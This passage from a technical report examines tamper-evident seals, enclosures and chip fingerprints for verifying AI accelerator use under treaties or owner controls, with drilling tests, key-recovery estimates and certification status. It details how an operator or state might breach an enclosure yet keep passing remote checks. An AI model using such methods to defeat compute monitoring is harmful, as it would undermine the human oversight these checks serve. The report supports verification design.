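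The metal seal had been in use since the 1960s, but inspectors could not verify it on the spot, and examining it in Vienna was partly subjective and took the equivalent of about two full-time staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International. These complaints were about the checking, not about a known break-in. The IAEA published a list of requirements for a better seal and adopted a new one that inspectors can photograph and verify on site. It planned to expand the new seal's use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal seals. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States used the same list to develop a seal that permanently turns brown where it is damaged, usually within a day.

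People rarely need to open nuclear stores, so they are easier to seal than data centres. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from Meta's experience with Llama 3, that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If each repair broke one seal, the cluster would use about 35,000 seals a year, nearly twice the 18,000 or so that the IAEA uses worldwide. Electronic seals would help, because they record each opening and the IAEA already lets operators open and close them. They cost a few thousand dollars each. At $3,000 per tray of four accelerators, sealing the cluster would cost $150 million, or 2.5% of the price of the accelerators at $30,000 each. Cankaya and colleagues want the entire monitoring system to cost less than 10% of the hardware's cost, and ideally less than 1%.

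Tampering with a server would also be harder to catch on camera than moving nuclear material. Moving the material often takes a crane, so infrequent pictures can still show it, whereas a technician might attach a small device to a server in a few minutes. A picture of an authorised repair also may not show whether the technician installed the right part.

### The case for sealed devices

Supporters of sealed devices reply that inspectors are intrusive. A foreign inspector in a data centre is close to some of the most valuable secrets a state or company has. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the verification catalogue acknowledges that inspections could begin almost immediately but would need a tighter and more detailed agreement. Secure chips would remove the need for continuing physical access, but they first need better protection against tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator's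 representatives accompany inspectors at all times, as in nuclear arms control. This makes spying harder but does not remove the objection to having inspectors on site.

Inspections also scale poorly. Monitoring a few huge data centres gives a cheat a reason to spread the work over many smaller ones, and according to the catalogue, a treaty might have to cover even fairly small sites. States could concentrate their accelerators in fewer places, as the catalogue recommends, but some devices have to be close to their users. Cankaya also wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible, for confidentiality as well as scale. A sealed device can respond to a remote check anywhere with a network connection, and checking more devices this way doesn't require more inspectors.

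The operator may also refuse entry. Baker and colleagues answer that a treaty can define refusal as a violation, and that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as evidence of a violation. Refusal would then give the verifier grounds to act, but no information about what happened inside. Sealed devices may continue to provide evidence while the two sides argue about a visit, although the operator can also cut off that evidence by disconnecting them.

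The case for inspectors is strongest in treaties between rivals with large, declared data centres. There are relatively few such sites, they already have guards and cameras, and neither side is likely to trust chips that the other could have altered. Seals still help there by reducing how much inspectors have to examine on each visit.

The case for sealed devices is stronger when a model's owner runs it on somebody else's machines. Cankaya's system protects the operator's secrets from the verifier, and the operator must hold the recorded data and be able to check every hash. In controlled deployment, the secrets belong to the owner, and the operator must not see them. A network tap could help the owner notice weights being sent out of the building, but it would not stop the operator from reading them off a circuit board with a probe. The owner needs either a sealed device or trusted guards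 next to the machines.

Sealed devices also suit small, scattered sites, where permanent guards would cost too much. A domestic regulator can combine remote checks and inspections more freely, because it can usually compel entry and because, as MIRI notes, domestic companies tend to be less willing than rival states to break the rules. It could rely on remote checks most of the time and send inspectors to a random sample of sites and to any site whose devices stop responding.

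## Can the enclosure be breached without the check failing?

An operator who opens the tray but leaves its chips alone can still pass any check that relies on the chips' signed reports. An enclosure prevents this only if it reacts reliably to a hole. The anti-tamper radio detected a needle at most but not all positions in a running server. For enclosures that supply a key, the most detailed public evidence comes from Immler and colleagues, who drilled into several of their 2019 covers and measured how the fingerprint changed.

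### Seven drilling tests

The researchers assumed that an attacker would need a hole at least 0.3 millimetres wide, a figure they derived from a test requirement for payment devices. Narrower holes may cut fewer electrodes. A 0.2-millimetre hole is certain to cut at least one, but a 0.1-millimetre hole may cut none.

The 128 differential nodes that supply the key were compared before and after each attack. A shift of about 6.7 femtofarads, the width of one interval after allowing for temperature changes, was enough to destroy a node.

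| Test | Nodes that no longer matched |
|---|---|
| One 0.3 mm hole near the start of a transmitter | 127 |
| One 0.3 mm hole near the middle of a transmitter | 47 |
| Two 0.3 mm holes | Almost all |
| One 0.33 mm hole that cut three electrodes | Not counted, but the damage was severe |
| The hole from the first test, widened to 0.33 mm | Not counted, but a clear shift remained |
| One 5 mm hole, after an attempted repair | 18 |
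| One 0.3 mm hole, after an attempted repair | 8 |

Based on the layout alone, a 0.3-millimetre hole should destroy at least 23 nodes. The unrepaired holes usually did much more damage, because the cut-off pieces of track are no longer properly grounded and disturb nodes elsewhere on the cover. But when the researchers widened the hole from the first test, most of this disturbance disappeared, so more drilling did not always mean more damage.

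The device also measures the 256 full capacitances, and these showed clear damage in all seven tests, including the two with repairs. A simpler check for cut tracks would have caught the unrepaired holes as soon as the device started, so the researchers switched that check off to test the other measurements.

Seven detections in seven tests are encouraging, but they don't establish a detection rate. Even if the tests had all repeated one experiment, a cover that missed a third of intrusions would still have had about a 6% chance of detecting all seven.

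### Eight wrong nodes

The repaired holes matter most, because they show that a cover can detect damage and still fail to protect its key.

Each node holds about 3.46 bits of min-entropy, the measure that allows for an attacker who guesses the likeliest values first. An unrepaired hole therefore destroys at least

23 × 3.46 ≈ 80 bits

The repaired 5-millimetre hole destroyed 62 bits and the repaired 0.3-millimetre hole only 28. A cluster testing 10¹⁵ guesses a second would need decades to try every combination of 80 bits, but only an hour or two for 62. An ordinary computer could probably try every combination of 28 bits in minutes.

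The device uses an error-correcting code rather than guessing. Temperature typically causes errors in no more than about five nodes, so the designers can choose a code that corrects five errors but not eight. If eight nodes are wrong, the device derives the wrong key and fails the check.

An attacker of the kind Maringer and Hiller analyse, who has copied the readings, is in a better position because only the eight wrong nodes remain unknown. There are about 200 million likely combinations to try. The right one would let the attacker decrypt the signing key and answer the verifier's nonce from any computer. The operator could then pass the check on behalf of the breached tray, which could no longer pass it itself.

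The attacker still has to get the readings out through the same hole, and Immler and colleagues know of no way to do that through one 0.3 millimetres wide. Their system also mixes in a secret from a chip, and the attacker would have to extract that secret.

The gap between five errors and eight is narrow, and a code that corrected slightly too many errors would hide the damage. Garb and colleagues note that many of the codes proposed for such enclosures do not address this problem. One earlier code corrects a node only if its value has moved into a neighbouring interval, as is typical of noise, and leaves larger jumps uncorrected.

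The full capacitances would help more if the key depended on them. At present they can only trigger an alarm, so an attacker who disabled the alarm circuit would not have to restore them. Immler and colleagues expect disabling the circuit to be difficult without destroying more of the cover. They also plan to investigate using the capacitances to help derive the key. This would be a real improvement for a remote verifier, because a damaged cover would then produce the wrong key even if the alarm were disabled.

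### Help the attackers had, and attacks nobody tried

The researchers gave themselves several advantages in the repair tests. Before drilling the 5-millimetre hole, they had already opened the chip they wanted to reach and left out the heatsink that would normally be in the way. They also did part of the repair before mounting the cover, while they could still reach both sides. They used that cover's actual values to choose the position of the smaller hole. They averaged 200 readings to remove noise that a real attacker would have faced. Even so, some attacks took several attempts.

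These advantages make the cover look worse at revealing repaired holes than it would be against an outsider with a single tray. The advantages are more realistic for a state that owns thousands of trays, can take some apart and can accept losing a few.

The researchers left other attacks untested. They could not try replacing a damaged area with a piece of another cover, because their laser could not cut the material, but they think differences between production batches would still show. They dismissed removing the whole cover as impractical, since the resin holds it in place and bending it back cracks the tracks. They were still developing equipment to test whether an attacker could measure the electrodes directly with fine probes. The best commercial probes add more than 20 femtofarads, about three times the width of an interval, so a crude attempt would disturb the values being measured.

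They looked for a way to read the fingerprint without damaging the cover, which would defeat any error-correcting code. Their X-ray scanner imaged the mesh in three dimensions through the copper shield, but they could not get any useful information about the node values from the images. The variations that matter are tiny irregularities spread over each capacitor's many overlaps. This is good evidence that an attacker with a commercial circuit-board scanner could not read the fingerprint this way, but a state may have better equipment.

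Holes much narrower than 0.3 millimetres are also possible. Garb and colleagues argue that they are hard to use, because a deeper hole has to be wider and commercial probes are too thick to follow a very narrow one. They accept that error correction can't solve this problem, so the protection has to come from other measures, such as a thicker casing.

### What a security certificate covers

A buyer who can't run such tests will usually look for a certificate. The best-known scheme is FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs with a Canadian agency. Of its four levels, level 2 requires tamper evidence and level 3 adds mechanisms that detect and respond to tampering, according to Trenton Systems, a computer manufacturer. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* explains that a level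 4 module must also protect itself against extreme temperatures and voltages. The current version, FIPS 140-3, adds tests at the higher levels for attacks that leave the hardware intact, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*. Reading secrets from a module's power use is one such attack.

NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) states that nobody has tested the listed products for reliability and that it gives no warranty. This is much weaker than the claim by Utimaco, which makes these modules, that level 4 protection makes the security of the surrounding building irrelevant. A validation also covers only particular versions. The security policy for IBM's 4770 module, reproduced in the sec-certs database, describes fixed configurations and does not allow firmware updates. That would be a serious restriction for an AI accelerator, whose firmware changes often.

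A higher certification level does not necessarily mean a finer mesh. HP's Atalla module, with tracks 1 millimetre wide, gained certificates at both level 3 and level 4. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the level 4 version also erased its keys when the temperature left a set range. Their own cover has tracks a tenth as wide as the Atalla module's, though they were aiming for something comparable to level 3.

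In some certification schemes, evaluators instead rate the effort needed for a complete attack, from making the hole to exploiting the device. The product passes if that effort is above a threshold. Immler and colleagues explain that a hole alone does not count as a successful attack. This approach reasonably assumes that some attack will always work, but a verifier then has to know whether the threshold was anywhere near the effort a state could put in.

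### Which level 4 modules have certificates now

IBM's 4758 card was the first product to reach level 4, under the original FIPS 140-1. Tech Monitor reported that it erased its secrets if it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage or extreme temperatures. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on the market, from IBM and a smaller company called Private Machines.

The certificates for these products are out of date or about to be replaced. NIST issued *Certificate #4558* (2023) for the IBM 4770, *Certificate #4553* for the IBM 4769, and *Certificate #3932* (2021) for Private Machines' ENFORCER R1, all under FIPS 140-2. The two IBM certificates ran until 21 September 2026, when every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate was due to move to a historical list.

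| Module | Standard | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4767 | FIPS 140-2 | Historical |
| IBM 4769 and 4770 | FIPS 140-2 | Due to become historical on 21 September 2026 |
| ENFORCER R1 | FIPS 140-2 | Due to become historical by the same date |
| ENFORCER R2 | FIPS 140-3 | Under review in September 2025 |
| Utimaco CSe-Series | FIPS 140-3 | Validation in progress |

The ENFORCER R2 is listed in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which tracks products awaiting validation. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list from the test laboratory atsec that runs to August 2026, includes the IBM 4769 and 4770 at level 4 but no level 4 product under FIPS 140-3. Other laboratories also test modules, so one may exist, but it is quite possible that no level 4 module currently has an active certificate.

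A product's certificate can become historical without anyone having broken the product. The IBM 4767 moved to the historical list only because its certificate had expired, according to NIST's *Certificate #3164*. Federal agencies should not buy modules on this list, but they can decide whether to keep using the ones they have, according to IBM's *FIPS 140-3 evaluation technology*.

Petrie and Aarne reported that nobody had publicly broken any of the four devices, although somebody had broken an older IBM coprocessor. This suggests that criminals and academic researchers have not found a working attack, since they tend to sell or publish what they find. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, which have good reason to keep an attack secret. None of the modules is an AI accelerator. The ENFORCER R1 is the most similar in form to the tray, because it is a stand-alone enclosure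 rather than a card, but its certificate concerns the protection of keys and cryptographic data.

### The cost of defeating an enclosure

Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. Their judgement does not rest on a published attack, but it is plausible. A small research team with a rotary tool reduced the visible damage to eight nodes, though it was working on its own cover and had a good deal of help. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the problem for a year and buy the certified modules for them to practise on.

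The cost per device, which they find difficult to estimate, may matter more than whether an attack exists. Suppose that developing an attack costs F and applying it to each tray costs c. Altering n trays then costs

F + n × c

If F is $50 million, a made-up figure but within a state's budget, altering 10,000 trays costs about $1.05 billion when c is $100,000 and $60 million when c is $1,000. A treaty partner could accept the first figure, because a cheat might do nearly as well by buying four undeclared accelerators for $120,000, at $30,000 each, as by altering a tray. The second figure would make the enclosure almost worthless to that partner. Neither figure would reassure a model's owner much, because stealing the weights requires breaching only one tray, which costs about $50 million in both cases.

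### Many devices and one flaw

The number of trays also affects the chance of being caught. If each altered tray has a chance q of being noticed, independently of the others, the chance that nobody notices any of n trays is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If an operator alters 100 trays and each has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that none is detected is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With only 14 altered trays, detection is already more likely than not. Petrie and Aarne make a similar argument about simple seals. They mention Cold War seals that people can apparently defeat, but think that doing this to a large fraction of the accelerators in a data centre without anyone noticing would probably be difficult.

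The calculation fails if the trays share a flaw. Suppose the operator has one method of getting in, and there is a 5% chance that it leaves a trace on every altered tray and a 95% chance that it leaves no trace on any. Each altered tray still has a 5% chance of being noticed, but the chance that nobody notices any of them is now 95%, whether the operator alters 100 trays or 100,000.

Reality probably lies somewhere between. If a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator has a method that leaves no trace, and otherwise trusts the original figure, the chance that all 100 trays go unnoticed is

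0.2 + 0.8 × 0.006 ≈ 20%

Beyond this point, checking more trays hardly helps, and the verifier needs better evidence about the method. An operator who can practise on spare trays will discard the methods that leave traces, so the 20% should rise with the operator's skill and patience.

An attacker can exploit some flaws without practice. For instance, a leaked copy of the firmware could get every disabled accelerator of the same type working again. Petrie and Aarne aim to make FlexHEG secure against attacks that leave the hardware intact, because an attacker can repeat those on any number of devices. They aim only for resistance to attacks that require opening the device.

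The 0.6% figure is useful only if someone examines the trays that stop replying and recognises the tampering. If each of 100 altered trays has a 5% chance of going silent, about five would do so. In a large cluster, where hardware fails every day, five more dead trays would not stand out.

### Secret designs

Makers of certified modules publish little about how their enclosures work. Petrie and Aarne attribute this to a common practice in hardware security, where attackers have more of an advantage than they do in cryptography. Secrecy has some value. In the last drilling test, the researchers used their knowledge of the cover's values to choose their position, and an outsider would have had less information. An attacker who has to work out a design from scratch also uses up time and devices.

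Secrecy works poorly for the tray's verifier, however, because the operator has many trays and can take some apart, whereas the verifier may never have seen inside one. So the operator will probably learn the design first. Confidential documents also leak. The 0.3-millimetre figure comes from a test requirement for payment devices that is officially available only under a confidentiality agreement, but Immler and colleagues point out that the requirement can be found on Baidu, a Chinese internet service.

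A rival state has another reason to reject a secret design, since it would have to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a way around the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne therefore want FlexHEG to be open source and third parties to be able to verify that it works as intended.

Immler's group published the layout and measurements of its 2019 cover, which allowed Maringer and Hiller to show that 128 nodes are too few for a 128-bit key. Outsiders can't do this kind of analysis on a module whose mesh is secret.

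The layout of the wrapping around IBM's module varies from device to device, so an attacker who knows the public design still does not know exactly where the tracks run in a particular unit. This variation might also help with shared flaws, because a method that worked on one tray would be less certain to work on the next.

The strongest reason to withhold some details of an attack is that owners can't repair a weak mesh with a software update, so publishing a working attack on trays already in use would help every operator who wanted to cheat. This is an argument for testing the enclosure publicly before mass production.

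### A convincing public test

Such a test would use finished trays, with accelerators running at full power and liquid cooling in place. Independent teams would get the complete design and several trays to practise on. Some teams should have the equipment and staff of a good government laboratory, because the claim being tested is about attacks by states.

To succeed, a team would have to alter a tray or extract its signing key, and then keep sending valid replies for several weeks. Making a hole in the enclosure would not be enough. The people playing the verifier would see only the replies from a mix of altered and untouched trays, and would have to decide which were which. Without the untouched trays, they could appear to succeed by raising the alarm every time.

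The teams should make far more than seven attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than 5% of intrusions, the verifiers would have to catch 59 out of 59. Even that result would apply only to the methods the teams had tried, and the teams would get better with practice.

The organisers should therefore also publish how much money and time each success took, and how many trays were ruined. The first success would indicate what it takes to develop an attack. If a team could then repeat it ten times, the later successes would give the cost per device that Petrie and Aarne found so hard to estimate.

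## Will an untouched device keep passing after years of use?

A check that tolerated no change in the fingerprint would catch every hole that disturbed the fingerprint, but it would also fail many untouched trays because of noise. Loosening the tolerance reduces false alarms but makes small intrusions easier to hide.

### How many errors to correct

In the 2019 capacitive cover, much of this tolerance comes from the error-correcting code. Immler and colleagues made the intervals wide enough that noise gives each node about a 0.1% chance of a wrong symbol. If the 128 nodes go wrong independently and the code corrects up to t of them, an untouched cover fails with probability

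P = Σ C(128, k) · 0.001ᵏ · 0.999¹²⁸⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than t

where C(128, k) is the number of ways to pick k nodes out of 128. A repaired hole in the drilling tests left eight nodes wrong, which gives a simple measure of how much room remains to catch an attacker.

| Errors corrected | Chance that an untouched cover fails | Wrong nodes beyond the limit after the repaired hole |
|---|---|---|
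| 0 | 12% | 8 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 in 4 million | 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 200 million | 3 |
| 6 | 1 in 12 billion | 2 |

Starting from three corrections, each additional one makes false alarms 40 to 60 times rarer. Five or six corrections looks like a good compromise, but these figures include only errors from noise. Heat and aging also cause errors that count toward the same correction limit.

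### Heat and cold

Immler and colleagues tested one measurement board with three top covers in a climate chamber. They cooled them from 20 to −20 °C, heated them to 60 °C and brought them back to room temperature. They left out the resin that normally holds a cover in place so that they could use the same board for all three. The covers behaved very similarly.

Most of the drift disappears when the device subtracts the average for each transmitter pair. If heat raises all 16 readings in a group by 2 femtofarads, the average rises by 2 as well, and the differences stay the same. The correction is imperfect because nodes with larger values drift more. In a representative group of 16 nodes, the remaining drift stayed below about 1.7 femtofarads. The designers allow for it by widening each interval:

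width = 2 × 3.29 × noise + 2 × drift

This roughly doubles the interval width, from 3.4 to about 6.7 femtofarads. Immler and colleagues calculate that the cover could tolerate a drift of about 5.4 femtofarads and still supply more than 3 bits per node, but the intervals would then be about 14 femtofarads wide. Damage that shifted a node by 5 femtofarads from the centre of its interval would change the symbol if the intervals were 6.7 femtofarads wide, but not if they were 14.

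Suppose a temperature change has already caused errors in five nodes, about the most that Immler and colleagues typically saw, and each of the other 123 has a 0.1% chance of error. A code that corrected seven errors, the most it could correct while still rejecting the repaired hole, would then fail at about one start in 3,600. This is a pessimistic case, but a tray restarting after a cooling fault might come close to it.

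Temperature is less of a problem for an attacker than for the designers. Immler and colleagues expect an attacker to work at the enrolment temperature, where heat causes no errors and the error-correcting code can use its full capacity to correct errors caused by damage. The tray's operator controls the cooling and could keep the device at that temperature.

The chamber also heated the covers evenly. In a working tray, the part of the cover above an accelerator could be much hotter than the edges. The nodes in a group would then drift by different amounts, and subtracting their average would remove less of the drift.

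### Humidity and ageing

To age the covers quickly, the researchers dried them at up to 110 °C, exposed them to 90 °C at 85% relative humidity, and dried them again. They repeated this several times, taking measurements between steps. Afterwards, most nodes had returned to within about 0.4 femtofarads of their enrolment values, typically much closer.

The exceptions were in the cover's flaps. The material expanded in the heat and strained the flaps, which had no resin or coating to secure them. A finished unit should do better, but Immler and colleagues did not age one.

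These results are good evidence that the copper and plastic are durable. They are weaker evidence of how long a tray would last, because the researchers did not convert the cycles into years of service and kept the measurement circuit out of the heat. The circuit may not matter much, since two different boards gave almost identical readings of the same covers, but both boards were working normally and an old one might not be.

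Immler and colleagues suggest enrolling a cover again in the field if it drifts too far. Somebody the verifier trusts would have to supervise this, as with a new reference for the anti-tamper radio. A rising count of corrected symbols in the tray's replies could show when the cover needs enrolling again.

The seal may need to last only a few years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that accelerators stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. A tray bought a year before that launch would need to keep passing for up to about five years. A treaty partner might want the seal to last longer, because older accelerators can still run models or train smaller ones.

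### Fingerprints from the GPU itself

Silicon PUFs age too, but there is little evidence on how aging affects fingerprints from AI accelerators. Tee and Happel made the processing units of an Nvidia H200 race to add 1 to a shared counter (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, 2026). Each unit records the value it finds there, and the order of arrival differs slightly from chip to chip. The verifier sends a number that sets random delays in the race, so each new number produces a new fingerprint.

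The test covered 24 rented GPUs, with ten runs for each of two such numbers. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%.

This method is a promising way to tell 24 chips apart, but a daily check needs to be far more reliable. If 1.2% of single runs failed, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 1,200 false alarms a day. Even the perfect score from paired runs is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%. Tee and Happel say they have yet to establish whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. They suggest recording fingerprints under a range of conditions, or modelling the drift and compensating for it.

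### False alarms across a fleet

Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 devices once a day, and each device derives its key afresh for every check. The verifier then makes 36.5 million checks a year. If an untouched device fails one check in a million, the verifier will see about 36 false alarms a year. If it fails one in a billion, the verifier will see about one false alarm every 27 years.

The alarm inside a running tray checks for tampering many more times. At 38.4 milliseconds per measurement, the 2019 circuit could measure its cover up to 2.25 million times a day. At that rate, if one measurement in a million set off the alarm by mistake, every tray would erase its keys about twice a day. Designers could widen the alarm's limits, which would hide small intrusions, or wait for several bad readings in a row, which would give an intruder more time. Immler and colleagues say the limits have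 to suit the application.

False alarms can also arrive together. The estimate of 36 a year is an average, and one failed coolant pump could push hundreds of trays outside their tested temperature range within an hour.

Ordinary breakdowns will probably be a bigger problem than either. At the rate Cankaya and colleagues estimated from Meta's experience, 100,000 accelerators would have about 17,500 hardware failures a year. Even if only a tenth of these kept a device from replying, they would outnumber the 36 false alarms by nearly 50 to one. Improving the PUF from one error in a million to one in a billion would therefore hardly reduce the number of cases the verifier has to investigate.

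### After a failed or missing reply

The verifier's easiest response to a failed check is to request another reading. Noise changes between readings, so an untouched tray that failed by chance will almost certainly pass the second time, while serious damage or steady drift will usually cause another failure. The verifier should limit the number of attempts, because a slightly damaged cover might also pass by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

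If the tray still fails, the verifier needs evidence from another source. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses devices that answer signed requests every few seconds. It warns that a lost connection is not reliable evidence of tampering, because AI chips often need maintenance or fail permanently. It suggests combining the replies with other information, such as data on networking and electric power. A tray that drew full power but sent no replies would be more suspicious than one that had lost its power supply.

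Harack and colleagues also suggest automatic consequences. A late request to renew an operating licence could trigger an inspection, and an enclosure that lost contact for longer than an agreed time would have to come in for reinspection. The time limit has to allow for ordinary network faults.

During the investigation, a model's owner can withhold new decryption keys from the tray, and a treaty partner can stop counting the tray as verified. Both measures are easy to reverse if the alarm was false.

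A device's built-in response to tampering may be irreversible. Petrie and colleagues include permanently disabling the accelerator as an option, and *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes tests of physical destruction. If each false alarm ruined a $30,000 accelerator, 36 a year would cost about $1.1 million, a small loss for a fleet worth $3 billion. But a cooling fault that set off this response in 5,000 accelerators at once would cost $150 million.

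A more cautious design would lock the signing key at the first sign of trouble and disable the accelerator only after clear damage, such as cut tracks. This would work for verifying past activity but is riskier for promises about future use, because an intruder might remove the accelerator's controls before the device disables it.

### Getting the heat out

A tray with four 1,200-watt accelerators produces 4.8 kilowatts of heat. Cooling it with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 7 litres a minute. At 2 metres a second, that flow requires a pipe nearly 9 millimetres wide, about 29 times the width of the holes that the 2019 cover is supposed to detect. Cooling with air would take roughly 3,500 times the volume.

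For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metallised foam, which would leave no straight path into the enclosure. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. A similar layer could protect the openings for liquid cooling. Both are design ideas, and they would have to let enough coolant through for years without clogging.

Warmer inlet water saves energy but causes temperature spikes in the chips, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). A PUF between the chip and its cooling plate would be exposed to the same spikes, so an operator might have to pay for colder water to keep the PUF reliable. The survey also describes immersion cooling, where the whole board sits in a non-conducting liquid. A capacitive cover might then need to be enrolled in the liquid, because liquid and air affect capacitance differently.

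### Spares instead of repairs

The estimate by Cankaya and colleagues implies about 0.175 failures per accelerator per year. At that rate, a sealed tray of four would have an even chance of running for its first year without a failure. A restart fixes some failures, so the number of spares needed to keep the tray sealed depends on how many are permanent.

For a 95% chance of still having enough working accelerators after a year, and assuming that they fail independently, an enclosure would need:

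| Share of failures that are permanent | Spares in a tray of 4 | Spares in a rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 17 |
| A quarter | 1 | 6 |

Larger enclosures use spares more efficiently because a spare can replace any failed accelerator in the same enclosure. If a quarter of failures are permanent, the operator has to buy 9% more accelerators than it needs when the enclosure is a rack, and 33% more when it is a tray. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that extra costs become a significant burden at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% where regulations require the system, and 20% where it has high-level support. At 9%, even the rack would probably need high-level support.

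The table covers only one year. If every failure were permanent, about half of the accelerators would fail within four years. Spare accelerators also don't help when a shared part breaks, such as a network card or a coolant connection. Designers could put the parts that wear out fastest, including pumps and power supplies, outside the seal.

Harack and colleagues consider allowing repairs while an inspector watches. They also describe a shared facility where both sides could examine hardware together, so that neither has to worry about what the other did in private. Supervised repairs would require fewer spares, but every repair would have to wait for an inspector, and they want more research on how much this would reduce efficiency.

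### From a chip to a data centre

Petrie and Aarne and Harack and colleagues both compare enclosures of different sizes. The main trade-offs are:

| What the seal surrounds | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Protection can begin early in the supply chain; attackers need advanced tools | Data leaving the chip needs encryption; the chip's maker has to help |
| Board | A failure or breach affects few accelerators | The seal has to fit closely around a particular design |
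| Tray | Designers can use standard outer dimensions | Little room for spares; coolant has to cross the wall |
| Rack | Spares are shared; links between accelerators stay inside | Something inside fails often; one breach exposes many accelerators |
| Data centre | Staff can repair equipment normally | Everyone who enters is inside the seal |

Chip-level protection would take the longest to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Including the time for older accelerators to become obsolete, the total is 3.7 to 7.9 years.

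Harack and colleagues see particular value in rack-sized groups of dozens to hundreds of accelerators, because operators already use such groups to train or run a model. They also describe an idea they call speculative, a data centre inside a shipping container. Both sides would inspect and seal it, and the owner could then move it to a secret location as long as it kept replying.

For the largest devices, ordinary building security serves as the enclosure. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for shielded racks inside a controlled facility with double-door entry points. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running models and argues that they can be built today with proven technology. Both assume that the operator wants to protect the hardware.

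The most practical arrangement may be for the manufacturer to seal each board separately inside a larger enclosure. A technician could then open the tray and replace a failed board with another sealed one without breaking any board's seal. The operator would lose only the failed board instead of the whole tray. The verifier would still need to check the connections between boards.

### What companies are building

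The most concrete new product protects a single chip. AMD announced its tamper-resistant Versal devices on 12 November 2026 in a press release, published by TechPowerUp as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. A second piece of silicon, the protection die, covers the entire back of the main die and contains sensors. The chip will not start if somebody removes or tampers with the protection die, according to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026). AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

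These chips combine ordinary processors with circuits that customers can reconfigure, and AMD is aiming them at defence, infrastructure, finance and data-centre networking. They cannot replace the large accelerators in the tray. One could perhaps serve as the auditable processor in a FlexHEG device, where a protected back would make its keys harder to steal. It would not detect a hole in the tray's lid.

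The new chips also have a sensor that detects ageing in memory elements, which AMD presents as an extra safeguard for keys. Sugue's report doesn't give an expected lifetime for the protection die or say how often untouched chips might fail to start.

TamperSec, where Happel works, is developing physical enclosures for AI hardware to stop people from extracting data or disabling controls built into the chip, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. The post advertised for an engineer to design and prototype the hardware, and it contains no test results. A team listed in PL Network's directory also says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware, but the entry includes no measurements.

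None of these announcements includes lifetime data. The ageing tests on the 2019 cover remain the most useful published evidence for an enclosure PUF, although they involved bare covers and no AI hardware.

A manufacturer could produce better evidence for some important claims fairly quickly. About 3 million starts without a failure would show with 95% confidence that an untouched tray fails fewer than one start in a million. With 100 trays each starting once a minute, this would take three weeks. Showing one in a billion the same way would take 57 years, so the manufacturer would have to rely partly on a model of the noise. Neither test would reveal slow ageing. To measure that, manufacturers would have to run some trays at full load in a real data centre for years and publish how far each fingerprint had drifted.

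## Can the verifier trust the factory record and the reply?

A tray that has passed every check for five years is still the tray that the factory enrolled. But if somebody built in a hidden function or kept a copy of the signing key before enrollment, the tray would pass just as reliably, because the factory made its record after the tray was compromised.

The enclosure adds to the difficulty because it keeps out anyone who later wants to check for something the manufacturer put in, as well as operators who want to tamper. Most inspection therefore has to happen before the device is sealed.

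*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists the assumptions that buyers of today's protected processors take on trust. Three concern the manufacturer: that the design is as secure as the company claims, that the factory built that design, and that nobody learned the secret from which the chip derives its keys. Each can fail on its own. An honest factory may build a design with a planted flaw, and a perfect chip offers little protection if an employee left with a list of private keys. Bellemare writes for people who build blockchain systems and treats the manufacturer as an adversary. A state whose rival makes the chips would do the same, but a model's owner who already buys from NVIDIA probably would not.

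The parts may also be counterfeit when they reach the assembly line. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels.

### Several witnesses, several tables

An obvious remedy is to stop leaving enrolment to the manufacturer alone. For the tray, representatives of each party could examine it while it is open and watch the staff close it. The tray would then measure its cover for the first time, generate a signing key inside and output the matching public key. Each representative would send a nonce over a short cable, check the signature, and write down the tray's number and public key.

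The manufacturer would normally supply the table of public keys. When several states rely on the devices, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring manufacture publish its own table from its notes, and that third parties compare the tables. If the manufacturer added an invented device to its table, or later changed a key, its table would no longer match the others.

The comparison can't reveal a fault that all the witnesses missed. If the tray contains a hidden transmitter, or the manufacturer knows the private key, every table will still list the same correct public key.

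*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes extending the monitoring to the whole production process. Each bloc would keep a representative in the factory, which would also have security cameras. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every auditable processor, and the chips would go to testing sites at random so that a corrupt factory could not rely on a corrupt tester. Customers would also receive devices at random. If 1,000 devices in a million were altered, an operator buying 10,000 would get about ten of the altered ones instead of all 1,000. A treaty partner could tolerate ten, but a model's owner could not if the operator can recognise them.

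### Opening a random sample

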